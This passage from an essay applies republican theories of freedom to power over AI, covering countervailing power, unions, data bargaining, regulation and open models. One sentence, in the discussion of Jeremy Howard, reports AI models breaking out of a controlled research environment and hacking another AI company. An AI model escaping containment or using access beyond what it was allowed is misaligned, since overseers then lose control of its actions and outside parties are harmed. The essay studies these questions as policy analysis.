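| Fixed fee plus price at cost | Reseller | 20 | 60 | 0 | 1,600 |

So strengthening the reseller doesn't benefit the public when the contract has a fixed fee. The two firms also have good reason to choose this contract, because together they earn only 1,200 when a dominant supplier sets a simple wholesale price.

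Even the lower retail price is three times what a unit costs. If many resellers competed fiercely, the retail price would fall close to the wholesale price, so a wholesale price of 20 would mean a retail price of about 20. But many small resellers would have trouble getting that wholesale price. *Countervailing power and consumer prices* (Dobson and Waterson, 1997) analyses this tension by modelling several retailers that negotiate with a monopoly supplier. Having fewer retailers gives each more influence over the supplier, but also more power over shoppers. In the model, shoppers pay less only if they regard the retailers as very close substitutes. Even then, the supplier may protect its profits by refusing to supply some retailers and dealing exclusively with others.

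American health care provides some evidence. Alexander (2020), in *Countervailing Power*, a white paper for the American Antitrust Institute, cites studies in which hospitals charged less where a few large insurers dominated the market. Other studies found that patients' premiums rose anyway. Alexander concludes that countervailing power reliably helps whoever exercises it but seldom helps consumers. The institute exists to promote competition, so its hostility to countervailing power is unsurprising, but the insurance studies still count against expecting large corporate customers of AI companies to protect the public.

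In a passage that Vance quotes, Galbraith conceded that his critics were probably right that shoppers benefited because retailing was competitive, and he admitted that he had been reluctant to rely on competition at that point in his argument. He also said he had been defending his theory by the wrong standard. He thought peace in the coalfields was well worth higher coal prices.

This second reply matters more for non-domination. A steelworker whose union contract protects him from arbitrary dismissal has less reason to flatter his foreman, even if steel gets no cheaper. Pettit would count that as a gain in freedom, and the price example doesn't count against it. But the gain goes only to the people who bargain, not to others such as loan applicants whom a bank scores with AI.

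### Workers and civil society

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson make the most prominent argument for countervailing power over AI in their 2023 book *Power and Progress*. In an excerpt, *It's time to rechart the course of technology*, they argue that the power of large technology companies affects what gets built as well as who profits from it. They think too much effort goes into automation, surveillance and advertising, and too little into tools that make workers more useful, such as software that shows a teacher where each student is struggling.

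Acemoglu and Johnson want to begin by changing how people talk about technology, as American reformers did in the Progressive Era. Public pressure could influence some managers and investors, and the young people technology companies hope to hire. It could also build support for new policies. MIT News' *An AI challenge only humans can solve* (2023) lists several, including taxes that reward employment more than automation, a tax on digital advertising, and ownership rights for internet users over their data. Acemoglu and Johnson want government to set the incentives and organised citizens to keep up the pressure, but they don't expect officials to design algorithms.

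Galbraith thought opposing power would normally appear by itself, but the two economists say British textile workers waited almost a hundred years for their incomes to rise. If AI changes work within a decade or two, a similar delay would be far too long, so the case for deliberately strengthening the weaker side is stronger than Galbraith made it. Public opinion alone looks like a weak tool for this, and the two economists doubt it will do much to move technology tycoons. Their 2023 case also rested partly on AI being bad at flexible, social tasks, which is less true now, but their complaint that a handful of entrepreneurs and engineers make the decisions about technology doesn't depend on that.

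Unions can back their arguments with strikes. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for almost five months in 2023. Under the contract they won, studios can't require a writer to use AI, must disclose when material they give a writer was generated by AI, and can't use AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit. Actors also struck that year and won rules on consent and pay for digital replicas. Both groups could hold out for these terms because the studios needed scripts and performances.

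The contracts bind the studios, which use AI, but not the companies that develop it. A union may win the right to influence when an employer uses a model and still learn nothing about how the model works. Marciniak points out that even the employer may be unable to inspect a proprietary system it relies on. But an employer that has promised disclosure to its staff has a reason to demand information from the developer, and a large employer might get it.

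The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives European workers some legal support, including rights to consultation, collective bargaining and fair working conditions. In Marciniak's view, these rights provide a basis for asking whether managers negotiate the introduction of AI at work or decide on it alone. The Charter mainly binds EU institutions and member states when they apply EU law, so in practice workers have to rely on the labour laws that put it into effect.

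Bargaining also affects who benefits when AI makes people more productive. In *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, Marciniak (2026) describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents who resolved 15 percent more issues per hour with AI assistance. The company could have used that gain to raise pay, shorten hours, or expand or cut its staff. Another study found that freelancers in occupations exposed to text and image generators lost both work and earnings, and a strong record did not protect them. Freelancers usually bargain alone, so Galbraith would have expected them to do badly. But the study doesn't show that a union would have saved their income, since clients who no longer need illustrators can ignore their union.

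### Bargaining over information

Journalists, researchers, writers and artists also produce work that AI companies want, but few of them can negotiate alone. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, trace this to an old problem in economics. Competition pushes the price of a good towards the cost of producing one more unit, which for information is almost nothing. Copyright, secrecy, public funding and the difficulty of extracting insights from large amounts of information have kept people producing it anyway. AI makes this extraction much easier, so more of the value goes to whoever has the computers and capital to exploit the information.

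Vincent and colleagues propose that producers pool the rights to their information in organisations they trust. A journalists' organisation, for example, would first try to stop AI companies from training on its members' work without permission. It would then estimate how much the work improves a model and negotiate over payment, permitted uses and what the company must report. It would need software to track where data came from and to let a company inspect data before buying it. Vincent and colleagues think this would also bring some accountability, since a company that keeps needing new data has to stay on good terms with the people who supply it. Outsiders could also use the withheld data to test models on material that wasn't in their training data.

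Antitrust law is the main obstacle. Rival newspapers that jointly set a price for their archives look very much like a cartel. Alexander explains that the US Supreme Court has never expressly accepted countervailing power as a defence. Apple tried a version of it after joining with publishers to fix e-book prices, arguing that Amazon's strength justified the scheme. The appeals court called this "marketplace vigilantism". Congress has made exceptions for unions and, since 1922, for farm cooperatives, mainly because it cared more about workers' and farmers' livelihoods than about competition in those markets.

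Vincent and colleagues want a similar exception, a safe harbour in which official guidance or rules would state that collective bargaining over information does not break antitrust law. Alexander would object, having argued that exemptions for intermediaries such as news organisations merely enrich them. The objection seems fair for large publishers, which could keep the licensing money and pay their reporters no more than before. It is less convincing for freelance illustrators, who are more like Galbraith's steelworkers. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that collective action by labour could produce a harmful cartel, so a safe harbour would need limits.

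In passages that Vance reproduces, Galbraith explained that farmers did well when they bought supplies together but badly when they tried to sell their crops together. A seller needs to be able to hold the product back, but the cooperative could not fully control what its members grew or sold, and farmers who stayed outside got a premium. A pool of newspapers might have a similar problem, because an AI company could offer a generous deal to the first one that left.

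Information producers also have a difficulty that farmers did not, because AI companies have already copied much of their work. They can withhold only what is new or still private. The proposal therefore looks more promising for news agencies and holders of medical data than for novelists whose books are already in the training data.

Vincent and colleagues doubt that conventional regulation could do the same job, because AI companies have political influence and governments struggle to coordinate across borders. Both points are reasonable, but their own plan relies on competition authorities to permit the bargaining, and probably on courts to stop companies from taking data without permission.

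### Checks among four actors

Many uses of AI involve more than two sides. When a city uses a company's model to help decide who gets housing benefit, the outcome depends on the residents, the city, the company and how the model behaves. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating certain advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. It doesn't claim that these systems are conscious or should count as persons. Lawmakers treat a company as an actor because of its position and its effects on society, even though it isn't a human being.

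Their framework distinguishes five kinds of power: economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical. Epistemic power concerns what people know, and narrative power concerns the stories through which they understand events. They propose tracing how AI shifts each kind of power among the four actors, then spreading authority across many institutions, roughly as a federal constitution does, so that the actors check one another. In the housing case, residents might have a right to human review, the city a right to inspect the model, and the company a right to challenge the city's orders in court.

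This has an advantage over Galbraith's theory, because the state is one of the actors that need checking. But treating the AI system as a separate actor could make it easier to avoid blame. The city could say that the model refused the claim, and the company could say that the city chose to use the model. As long as people control these systems, it seems safer to look for the person or company behind the software, as Pettit does. Treating the system as a fourth actor would be more useful if AI systems often acted against the wishes of everyone responsible for them.

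### How law can help people organise

Checks of this kind do little for residents who lack the organisation, money or expertise to use them. In *Constructing Countervailing Power* (2021), the law professors Kate Andrias and Benjamin Sachs argue that limits on campaign spending and better protection of voting rights are not enough to offset the political influence of wealth. They want laws that help poor and working-class people organise as tenants, debtors and benefit recipients as well as workers.

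The political scientist Martin Gilens found that when rich and poor Americans want different things, government policy bears no relation to what the poor want. Researchers have found an exception where citizens belong to large, politically active membership organisations. This doesn't prove that the organisations cause the difference, because people may be more likely to join groups that already have influence. But they plausibly do, since they pool small contributions, keep track of what officials do and tell officials what members want.

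In a shorter piece, *Law and Organizing for Countervailing Power*, Andrias and Sachs argue that such laws should explicitly grant collective rights, secure money and information for organisations, and protect online and offline meeting places from surveillance. The laws should also forbid retaliation, give organisations someone to bargain with, and protect protests and strikes.

Andrias and Sachs's list is easy to apply to AI, though they were not writing about it. Suppose a few thousand small businesses have all built their services on one model. The AI company knows who they are, but they don't know one another. A law could require the company to forward an association's invitation to its customers, forbid it to cut off those who join, and oblige it to negotiate over notice periods and prices, which no official would set. Members would still need to be able to vote out the association's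 leaders and to leave, or the association might come to dominate them too.

The Forge, a publication for organisers, gives two American precedents. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protected union organising. The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 obliged banks to serve local communities, which gave community groups a target for their campaigns. A legal duty on AI companies to treat dependent customers fairly might give user groups a similar target. Giving these groups a formal place in regulation (tripartism) would go further, but it would also create an incentive to capture them.

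Such laws are hard to pass. *The Chicken-and-Egg of Law and Organizing* (Sachs and Andrias, 2024) acknowledges that a movement may already need power to win the laws that would help it become powerful. In their shorter piece, Sachs and Andrias had put some hope in sympathetic cities and states, whose reforms can spread. This could work for AI in city offices or local workplaces, but it would help much less with decisions about how to train a model, which a company makes once for all its customers.

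### When people have nothing to withhold

A union can bargain because the employer needs its members' work. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, thinks AI could eventually end that need. In a podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, she said that labour is valuable partly because nobody can seize it. A ruler can imprison workers but then loses their work. Launching a coup, invading a country or running a company like Amazon requires many people to cooperate, and any of them might refuse. If AI systems could do all their work, a small group could carry out plans that most people would find abhorrent.

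The rich would also gain a new advantage. Hiring and coordinating people is slow, but someone with enough money and computing power could copy a capable AI worker millions of times. A government that got its revenue from the AI industry instead of from taxes on wages would depend less on its citizens, much as some oil-rich autocracies do now.

Hadshar doesn't expect countries like the United States to abolish elections. In one of her scenarios, candidates compete by offering better state handouts, voters are content because they are getting richer, and a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Pettit would say these voters live under kindly masters, who would no longer need anything from them.

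The argument depends on AI doing most or all human work. Hadshar said she would not be very worried about extreme concentration of power if AI stayed at its 2025 level. AI has advanced a good deal since then, but employers still need most of their workers. During a partial transition, workers who do the remaining essential tasks might gain bargaining power, though there could be fewer and fewer of them.

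One reply is that, besides labour, AI companies need land, electricity and water for their data centres, and local people can sometimes withhold these. Marciniak recounts that in 2024 a Chilean environmental court partly annulled the approval of a Google data centre and required a new assessment of how climate change would affect the local aquifer. Google withdrew its design and said the new one would use air cooling. Ireland now requires new data centres to provide generation or storage capacity to match the electricity they may draw. Better AI doesn't remove the need for a site and a grid connection. But a company can often build elsewhere, and communities that bargain over a site are likely to get better terms on water or electricity rather than a say in how the model behaves.

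Customers' ability to withhold their money is a weaker reply, because people who have lost their wages can spend only what the state or the owners of AI give them. New information may keep its value for longer, since a model can't know what happened at a town meeting unless someone reports it, though cameras and AI agents could eventually do some of that reporting.

Workers could also use their bargaining power while they have it to win protections that will outlast it. The screenwriters' contract ran for only three years, and a union that has to renegotiate after studios stop needing writers would be in a poor position. A legal right or a share in a company's ownership would last longer. Hadshar worries that such protections could survive on paper but stop having any effect, because AI could replace the judges, civil servants and journalists who make them work.

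Hadshar considers the objection that people would be unlikely to let this happen, since nearly everyone would lose, including many of today's elites. She replies that events could move faster than institutions can respond, that secret deals and biased AI systems could hide what was happening, and that wars or unemployment could distract people. Some of those who could have resisted might also be getting rich. None of this shows that resistance would fail, but it does suggest that people should organise before they lose their leverage.

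Her remedies would give the weaker parties the same technology as the strong ones. She wants legislatures, courts and investigative journalists to have the best AI systems, not only the executive branch. She also favours spreading computing power more widely, public fact-checking tools, and more openness about what AI companies and governments can do and the deals they make. This is close to Galbraith's idea, except that the weaker side gets its strength from AI instead of from its members' labour.

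Giving these parties access to AI models would work only if the access were secure. A court that used a company's model to investigate that company would depend on the company as much as a newspaper that uses such a model to search its archives. The court would need either a legal right to continued service or a capable model running on computers it controlled. The state would probably have to provide either one, so citizens would still need some way to control the state once it no longer needed their work.

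## The case that oversight adds arbitrary public power

Pettit argues that citizens can avoid public domination by controlling the state. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that this can't work, because a public strong enough to control the state would itself dominate each of its members. If he is right, nobody can control an AI regulator in the way Pettit's theory requires.

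### Simpson's dilemma

Simpson takes two premises from Pettit. The first is that a powerful party's goodwill doesn't make anyone free, so something outside its own will has to restrain it. The second is that the people control the state because they are ready to resist it through voting, protest, civil disobedience and, in the extreme case, revolution.

He then imagines a slave with three masters. No master is strong enough to interfere with the slave on her own, but any two could do it together. If one master is eager to interfere and the other two refuse to join in, the slave depends on those two, since he would suffer if either changed her mind. Simpson thinks the slave is still unfree even if all three are benevolent. Harming him would then take two changes of heart instead of one, but he would still be wise to flatter his masters, and only their good nature restrains them.

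A more realistic example concerns a Dalit, a member of the group at the bottom of the Indian caste system, who takes water from a village well that higher castes also use. He is strong and carries a knife, so he could fight off one attacker but not several. If every villager came to reject the caste system, he could fetch water without fear. But only their new convictions would stop the villagers from attacking him, and they could abandon those convictions. Simpson argues that, by Pettit's own standard, they would still dominate him.

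Pettit could answer that people who haven't joined forces have no power as a group. But then nobody would control the state, and it would dominate everyone, because no citizen can overthrow a government alone and "the people" are not an organisation that can take decisions. Simpson thinks the people hold their power jointly, just as holidaymakers on a beach can jointly have the power to save a swimmer by forming a human chain before they have linked arms. But if groups have power before they form, then any group that could gang up on someone dominates them, and everyone lives among such groups. An equal say in the group doesn't protect people from this. A gang member whose friends attack him has no control over the attack, even if he has as much influence in the gang as anyone else.

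Simpson concludes that people have to rely on one another's civic virtue, and that any workable idea of freedom must allow for this. His argument doesn't justify leaving AI companies unregulated, because their customers would still depend on the companies' character. But if he is right, character matters much more than Pettit allows. Companies with dependable values and regulators with dependable officials would threaten freedom less than those without them.

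### When a crowd has power

Lovett, whose account of arbitrary power is less demanding than Pettit's, joined him in answering Simpson. *Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit 2019) sets out Simpson's argument in ten steps and rejects the fifth, the assumption that if the people have power before they organise, then unorganised groups in general have it too. Lovett and Pettit accept that self-restraint is not enough to remove domination, so the dispute is almost entirely about what gives a group its power.

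Their example is a woman who jogs through the same park every evening. Any two people who live nearby could overpower her together. But even if two of them want to, they can't do it unless each knows what the other wants and both know of a plan, such as a time and place to meet. Finding out is risky, because in a healthy society most people would be appalled by the question. Until they find out, the pair might acquire power over her but do not yet have it.

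In a café in the American South in the early twentieth century, by contrast, the white customers all knew that if one of them told a black customer to leave, the rest would back him up. They dominated that customer even if nobody told him to leave.

Lovett and Pettit think citizens of a healthy democracy are like the café customers when they face an abusive government, and like the strangers in the park when they face one another. Civic groups watch the government, citizens can plan a protest from their memories of past ones, and each protester can expect support. Someone who tried to turn the public against a random individual could not expect such support and would probably meet opposition.

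Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, made a similar point with a game. Two people can stop a third from doing something, but only if both contribute, and contributing is a burden. If each expects the other to contribute whenever both care enough about stopping the third person, both will contribute in those cases. If each expects the other to do nothing, neither will contribute, however much they care, because contributing alone is a burden and achieves nothing. The burdens and the possible preferences are the same in both cases, but the pair has power over the third person only in the first.

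Lovett and Pettit's reply is convincing about the park but less so about the three masters. They concede that the masters could easily agree on a plan, and that the slave might reasonably fear them before they did. They say he fears the probability that the masters will acquire power over him, since they don't have it yet. But a slave who has to flatter his masters because they could easily reach an agreement is hardly freer than one whose masters have already reached it. Simpson's examples show that non-domination is fragile, but not that it is impossible. He published a rejoinder to Lovett and Pettit, *Freedom and Trust*, in 2019.

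The philosopher Niko Kolodny has raised the related objection that the public doesn't need to organise an attack on anyone. It only has to stop restraining the state and let the state attack. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) replies that people who can check a government together may have no way of deciding together to stop. Drivers who jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, for example, have no joint plan for abandoning those rules.

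This answers the charge that the public is a master, but a government can still mistreat an unpopular minority if too few people object. People don't have to coordinate to be indifferent. Popular control therefore protects people best when others would notice their mistreatment and care about it. Millions of users would notice if a regulator took away a popular chatbot, but hardly anyone would notice if it quietly pressed a company to drop one small customer whom officials disliked.

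Dzoba, in *Guarding Against Imperium*, accepts Pettit's ideal but argues that the institutions Pettit proposes would leave citizens poorly equipped to control the state. Legislators have a kind of influence over the law that ordinary voters lack, and nothing guarantees that voters' influence will push the law in the direction they want. Dzoba would give citizens more direct ways to check officials and affect legislation. Voters would probably have even less control over an AI regulator, because they don't choose its staff and few of them could follow its technical work.

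### What governments want from AI

Simpson's argument would apply even if everyone acted well. Tabarrok (2024) raised a more practical objection in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*. He argued that people who fear AI should not want governments to have more control over it, because governments have strong incentives to use that control badly.

One reason is that politicians think in the short term. Most of the damage from an AI catastrophe would fall outside any single country and might come after the next election. Tabarrok points to public debt, which leaves costs to future generations, and to governments that subsidise fossil fuels but neglect a carbon tax.

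Governments restricted civilian nuclear power while racing one another to build nuclear weapons. Tabarrok expects a similar pattern with AI, in which regulation slows useful products while armies and police forces press ahead with weapons, surveillance and propaganda.

Governments also hand out favours, or rents, to small, well-organised groups. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, senators asked how AI companies would pay royalties to local news organisations and to the country singer Garth Brooks. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted a warning by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and then suggested that Altman may have been thinking of the effect on jobs.

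Tabarrok's main example of a redirected power is the National Environmental Policy Act, which American environmentalists won around 1970. It requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions. According to Tabarrok, highways and oil and gas projects now have exemptions that solar farms, wind farms and high-speed rail lack, so a law meant to protect the environment obstructs clean energy. He expects any system in which AI companies need permits for their models to be redirected in the same way.

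The nuclear case shows that a government may exempt itself from the caution it imposes on others, but it doesn't show that lighter regulation of power stations would have led to fewer bombs. The environmental law is good evidence that a safety measure can do the opposite of what its supporters wanted. It is weaker evidence that such measures give officials arbitrary power, since, as Tabarrok himself says, the environmental laws of that period restrict the federal government more than anyone else. His claim that no government would seriously consider rules against misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against human interests, was already doubtful in 2024, because Britain had by then set up a state institute to study such dangers.

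Readers of Tabarrok's post replied that companies are no more trustworthy. One asked why anyone should hand the problem to firms that care only about next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that markets make owners think further ahead than politicians do. He argued that a farmer about to retire won't exhaust his soil because that would lower the price of his farm, while a politician about to leave office has no similar asset to protect.

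This is a fair point about damage the owner would pay for. But the price of a farm doesn't reflect pesticides that drift into the neighbours' wells unless somebody can make the farmer pay. Shareholders likewise can't lose more than their shares are worth, even if their company's model does ten times that much damage. So the farm example supports liability laws better than it supports leaving companies alone.

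Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, gave the best-known reply from the safety side in a comment under the post. He agreed that regulation often goes wrong and that companies may capture it, but he thought that leaving the most advanced AI unregulated would be even more dangerous. His minimum proposal would require companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could run a secret project, and to publish their reasons for thinking those systems safe. His most ambitious proposal was to move all research on human-level AI into a single United Nations project, where a diverse group of countries would vote on each major training run.

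The researcher Richard Ngo answered that supporters of regulation had written very little about how it could make things worse. He thought the strictest measures had a significant chance of leading to totalitarianism, or of putting governments in charge of alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) when they might be worse at it than companies. These concerns apply much more to the United Nations project than to public reporting, which informs the public without giving officials much power.

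From a republican point of view, Kokotajlo is right that leaving companies alone also leaves power unchecked. A newspaper that depends on one company's model gains nothing from officials being unable to interfere. But this shows only that there is a problem for public power to solve. Whether a particular power would solve it depends on what officials could do with it.

### Force and exit

A state, unlike a company, can fine people, imprison them, seize their property and make its decisions binding on everyone in the country. If an AI company stops serving a newspaper, the editor can look for another supplier, but a government ban on serving the newspaper would leave no lawful supplier.

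States are also hard to leave. Pettit quotes Kolodny's observation that it is hard to avoid dealing with the state and almost impossible to live outside any state's jurisdiction. A citizen who wants to leave may have to learn a new language and find a country willing to admit her, whereas a chatbot user can switch to another product in an afternoon.

The contrast between government and company power is less sharp for customers, such as hospitals, that depend heavily on one model. Companies also rely on the state's force when they ask courts to enforce their contracts and property rights. But a company acting alone can't jail its critics, which is a good reason to demand stricter limits on officials than on executives.

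Pettit divides the state's dangerous powers into three kinds. A state has corralling power if it can keep people inside its borders against their will, discriminatory power if it can treat similar cases differently, and discretionary power if it can impose whatever general laws it likes. He would check corralling power with a constitutional right to leave, discriminatory power with the rule of law and independent courts, and discretionary power with elections and contestation. He regards the need to live under some state as a fact of history, not a sign of any one state's power.

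His remedy for discrimination may be weaker for AI than for most industries. A law about restaurants covers so many businesses that officials would struggle to aim it at one owner. There are only a few frontier AI companies, so a government could write a rule in general terms, such as a limit on the computing power used in training, and set the limit so that it affects only the company the government dislikes. A court might see nothing wrong in the text. To detect the abuse, it would have to examine the government's reasons and the rule's effect on each company.

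### Power to block and power to command

Governments could hold two very different kinds of power over AI companies. With a power to block, a public body could stop a company from releasing a model or cutting off a customer, for example. With a power to command, it could make a company take actions such as handing over user data, supplying the army or changing what a model tells people about the government. Tabarrok's permits are an example of blocking, but the uses of AI he fears most, in weapons and propaganda, would more often involve command.

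A power to block a company's decisions can add a safeguard, whereas a power to command the company adds another party who can do harm. If a newspaper is investigating the company whose model it uses, a blocking rule would let the company cut off the newspaper's access only with the approval of an independent tribunal. Under a power to command, the company could still cut off access freely, and a minister could also order it to do so.

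Suppose, for illustration, that the company and the public body would each misuse their power with probability 0.2, independently of each other. With no public body involved, the probability that the newspaper wrongly loses the model is 0.2. With the tribunal, the newspaper wrongly loses the model only if both misuse their power, so the probability falls to 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. With the minister, it wrongly loses the model if either does, so the probability rises to 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36.

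Independence is a strong assumption, since a company and a government may have the same reasons to misuse their power. The newspaper might be investigating a contract between them, or the company might have captured the tribunal. If the correlation between the two kinds of misuse is r, the probability that both occur is 0.04 + 0.16r, and the probability that at least one occurs is 0.36 − 0.16r.

| Correlation between company and public misuse | Harm that needs both | Harm that either can do alone |
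|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 1 (always together) | 0.20 | 0.20 |

At full correlation, the tribunal is useless because it approves every wrongful withdrawal. The minister adds no danger, because he gives a bad order only when the company would have acted badly anyway. So it matters whether a regulator is independent of the companies as well as the government.

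With the tribunal in place, the newspaper also faces parties who can harm it only by acting together, much like Simpson's slave. On Lovett and Pettit's account, the company and the tribunal jointly dominate the journalists only if they could coordinate whenever they wished. Judges who have no private contact with the company are more like the strangers in the park, while officials who see its executives every week and hope to work for them later are closer to the masters.

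If a company needs a regulator's approval to release a model, a harmful model is released only if both make a mistake, but a mistake by either can keep a useful model from the public. With the same illustrative numbers, the probability of a harmful release falls to 0.04, while the probability of wrongly withholding a useful model rises to 0.36. Whether requiring approval is worthwhile depends on how bad each mistake would be. It makes most sense for models that could cause a catastrophe and least for ordinary products, especially if established companies can bear delays more easily than newcomers.

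Officials who can block a model can also use that power to give the company orders. An official who may refuse approval for any reason can tell a company that its model will pass once it stops criticising the minister. The company may well agree, and then there will be no refusal on record for anyone to challenge. Governments can also use contracts and penalties as threats, and Anthropic has already gone to court against the US government. An official has much less to bargain with if the law lists the permitted grounds for refusal, sets a deadline and lets the company appeal. The model's users also need a right to challenge the deal, since the company may be happy with it.

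### What the probabilities leave out

Carter and Kramer think a power reduces freedom only to the extent that its holder is likely to use it, so they could rely on the table alone. Pettit thinks probability is only one reason to worry about power. He distinguishes the possibility that somebody might gain power over you from the power that somebody already has to interfere with you. How much you should worry about a future master depends on how likely he is to appear, but an actual master gives you a further ground for complaint, however unlikely he is to interfere.

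The same illustrative numbers can express this if they measure how likely the newspaper is to lose its model when a powerful party wants it to, rather than how likely it is to lose the model overall. If the company wants to cut the newspaper off, it will succeed with probability 1 when there is no tribunal and 0.2 when there is an independent one. A minister with the power to command would also succeed with probability 1. Electing a kinder minister might reduce the chance that he wants to cut the newspaper off from 0.2 to 0.01, but nothing would stop him if he did want to. Lovett and Pettit want interference to be as unlikely as possible whenever a powerful party is inclined to interfere, however rare those occasions are.

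The table also counts only occasions when somebody misuses power, and leaves out what people do to avoid becoming a target. Ingham and Lovett give the example of a wife whose husband has a legal right to stop her from taking a job. The right harms her even if she is certain he would never use it. Employers don't know that, so they don't try to recruit her, and she has less reason to learn skills that would interest them. A minister's power over AI companies could have similar effects. Even if he had never given an order, investors might avoid a company that had annoyed him, and engineers might train its models to be bland about politics.

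Ingham and Lovett use this to identify which remote dangers people can ignore. Suppose everyone learned that a powerful person would never act in a certain way, and knew that everyone else had learned it too. If nobody would then behave differently, the danger didn't matter to freedom. By this test, a law against kidnapping is enough protection, even though a few people might be mad enough to break it, because ordinary people already live as if nobody would. The minister's power would fail the test if investors and engineers would change their plans on learning that he was harmless.

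A harder case is a power that nobody knows about. The philosopher Gerald Gaus imagined a former Soviet general in Ukraine who kept a battery of nuclear missiles in working order as a hobby. Gaus thought it absurd to say that people became freer when the general gave the missiles up, since he had never affected their lives. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* accepts that they did become freer and treats such cases as a sign that institutions have left a dangerous power unsupervised.

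Gaus seems right that it is strange to call this a loss of freedom. For a missile, the word "danger" would do just as well. The republican answer is more persuasive for a forgotten emergency law that lets a minister take over any AI company's models without going to court. Such a law might do no harm for decades, but a new minister could find it on his first day in office, and the models' users would then have no time to organise against it.

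## The case for competition and open models instead of oversight

Someone who distrusts both companies and ministers could try to make people less dependent on either. If a newspaper can switch to another model in an afternoon, its journalists have little reason to please the company that made the old one, and they don't need an official to protect them. On this view, the best protection comes from many competing AI companies and from open-weight models. Developers of these models publish the weights, which are the numbers set during training, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own computers and modify it.

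### Exit as protection from domination

In *Exit Left*, the political scientist Robert Taylor (2017) works out a republican version of this idea. He accepts Pettit's definition of freedom but thinks republicans rely too heavily on political remedies, such as elections, regulators and unions. Some earlier republicans, above all Adam Smith, had seen markets as an escape from feudal masters. Smith observed that a tradesman with a thousand customers owes something to all of them but doesn't depend absolutely on any one.

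Taylor reworks Pettit's example of the drinks cupboard, in which Andrea controls Bob by giving him instructions about her keys. If many people offered to look after the keys and Andrea could drop any who proved careless, she would hardly need to instruct them, because her choices would show what she wanted and they would compete to provide it. Taylor thinks being able to leave can protect people from spouses, employers and even governments in the same way. Many people lack the money or information to leave, so Taylor would also give them both.

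In an earlier article, *Market Freedom as Antipower* (2013), Taylor argued that competition restrains market power and in the limit eradicates it. Suppose a model is worth V to a customer, the best alternative is worth A, and switching costs S. If the company withdraws its model, the customer loses V − A + S, which is also roughly the most the company can extract by threatening to withdraw it. In the limit, where the alternative is just as good and switching is free, that amount is zero.

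Now suppose the model is worth 100 to both a casual user and a hospital, and the best alternative is worth 95. Switching costs the user 1 and the hospital 60. Adding the 5 points of lost value, the company can make the user worse off by up to 6 and the hospital by up to 65. If a rival released an equally good model, these losses would fall to 1 and 60. Better rivals would therefore remove almost all of the company's power over the casual user but little of its power over the hospital, which needs switching to become cheaper.

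The political theorist Paul Sagar (2019) argues in *Liberty, Nondomination, Markets* that markets are a serious problem for republicans. He argues that if the mere possibility of arbitrary interference makes people unfree, the spread of markets has put most people in the world in the position of slaves. He adds that Pettit's major works hardly discuss this problem. Pettit (2006) did address it in an article, *Freedom in the market*, where he defended limits on property and exchange without condemning commerce as such.

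Sagar's conclusion seems too strong for a market with many sellers. If one baker refuses to serve a customer, the customer can go to another. All the bakers together could deny her bread, but they would have to coordinate first, and Lovett and Pettit don't think strangers who haven't coordinated have that power. Sagar's objection is more serious where there are few sellers, since five AI companies could coordinate much more easily than five hundred bakers.

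### Licences and the closed frontier

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, made an early and influential case against licensing AI developers. In 2023 a group of researchers, many with ties to OpenAI and Google, proposed safety standards for the most capable models and ways to enforce them. Howard replied in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, even a pen, will never do harm. He concluded that a regulator who insists on a guarantee must deny the public access to the model itself and allow them only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT.

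The people inside the company would still have the full model. They could study it, retrain it and use it to build the next one, so their lead would grow. Everyone else who wanted power would try to steal the model or get a job at the company or the regulator. The licensing board, which would decide who could build the technology, might become the most powerful group in the world.

Howard wanted governments to regulate how people use AI, particularly in risky fields like medicine, and to require people to disclose when they connect it to sensitive infrastructure. He thought developing a model could not itself cause harm, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. A later incident undermines this part of his argument. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment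 and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Howard could call that experiment a use of the models, but then rules about use would have to apply inside the laboratories too.

He also thought that controls would be futile, partly because thousands of companies could afford the roughly $100 million needed to train a leading model. According to Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the cost had reached billions by 2026. The higher cost makes controls easier to enforce, but it also leaves fewer people with full access, which was Howard's main worry.

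Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, takes the dangers of AI seriously and doesn't support openness at all costs. But he worries about a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can do leading research only if a few companies let them. His example is an Anthropic policy that could silently make its product's answers worse for users who seemed to be training competing models. Researchers objected that the company hadn't told users, and Anthropic reversed the policy. Konwinski says that "good intentions are not a governance system", and he objects, as Pettit would, that Anthropic assumed the decision was its to make, whether or not it decided well.

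The episode also shows a limit of exit, since customers can't leave over a policy they don't know about. A rival that treats them better gains nothing from it if they don't know about that either. Companies have to disclose their policies before competition can help customers, and a law may be the only way to get that disclosure.

Konwinski's remedy is a research commons that would give independent scientists computing power on the scale of the leading companies. He compares it to the open protocols that let people build on the early internet without permission. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it, though he concedes that it wouldn't match the budgets of the largest laboratories. Whoever allocated the computing power would have some power over the scientists. But a scientist who was refused it would be no worse off than before, whereas a licensing board could stop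 her research altogether.

### The exchange between Baker and Amodei

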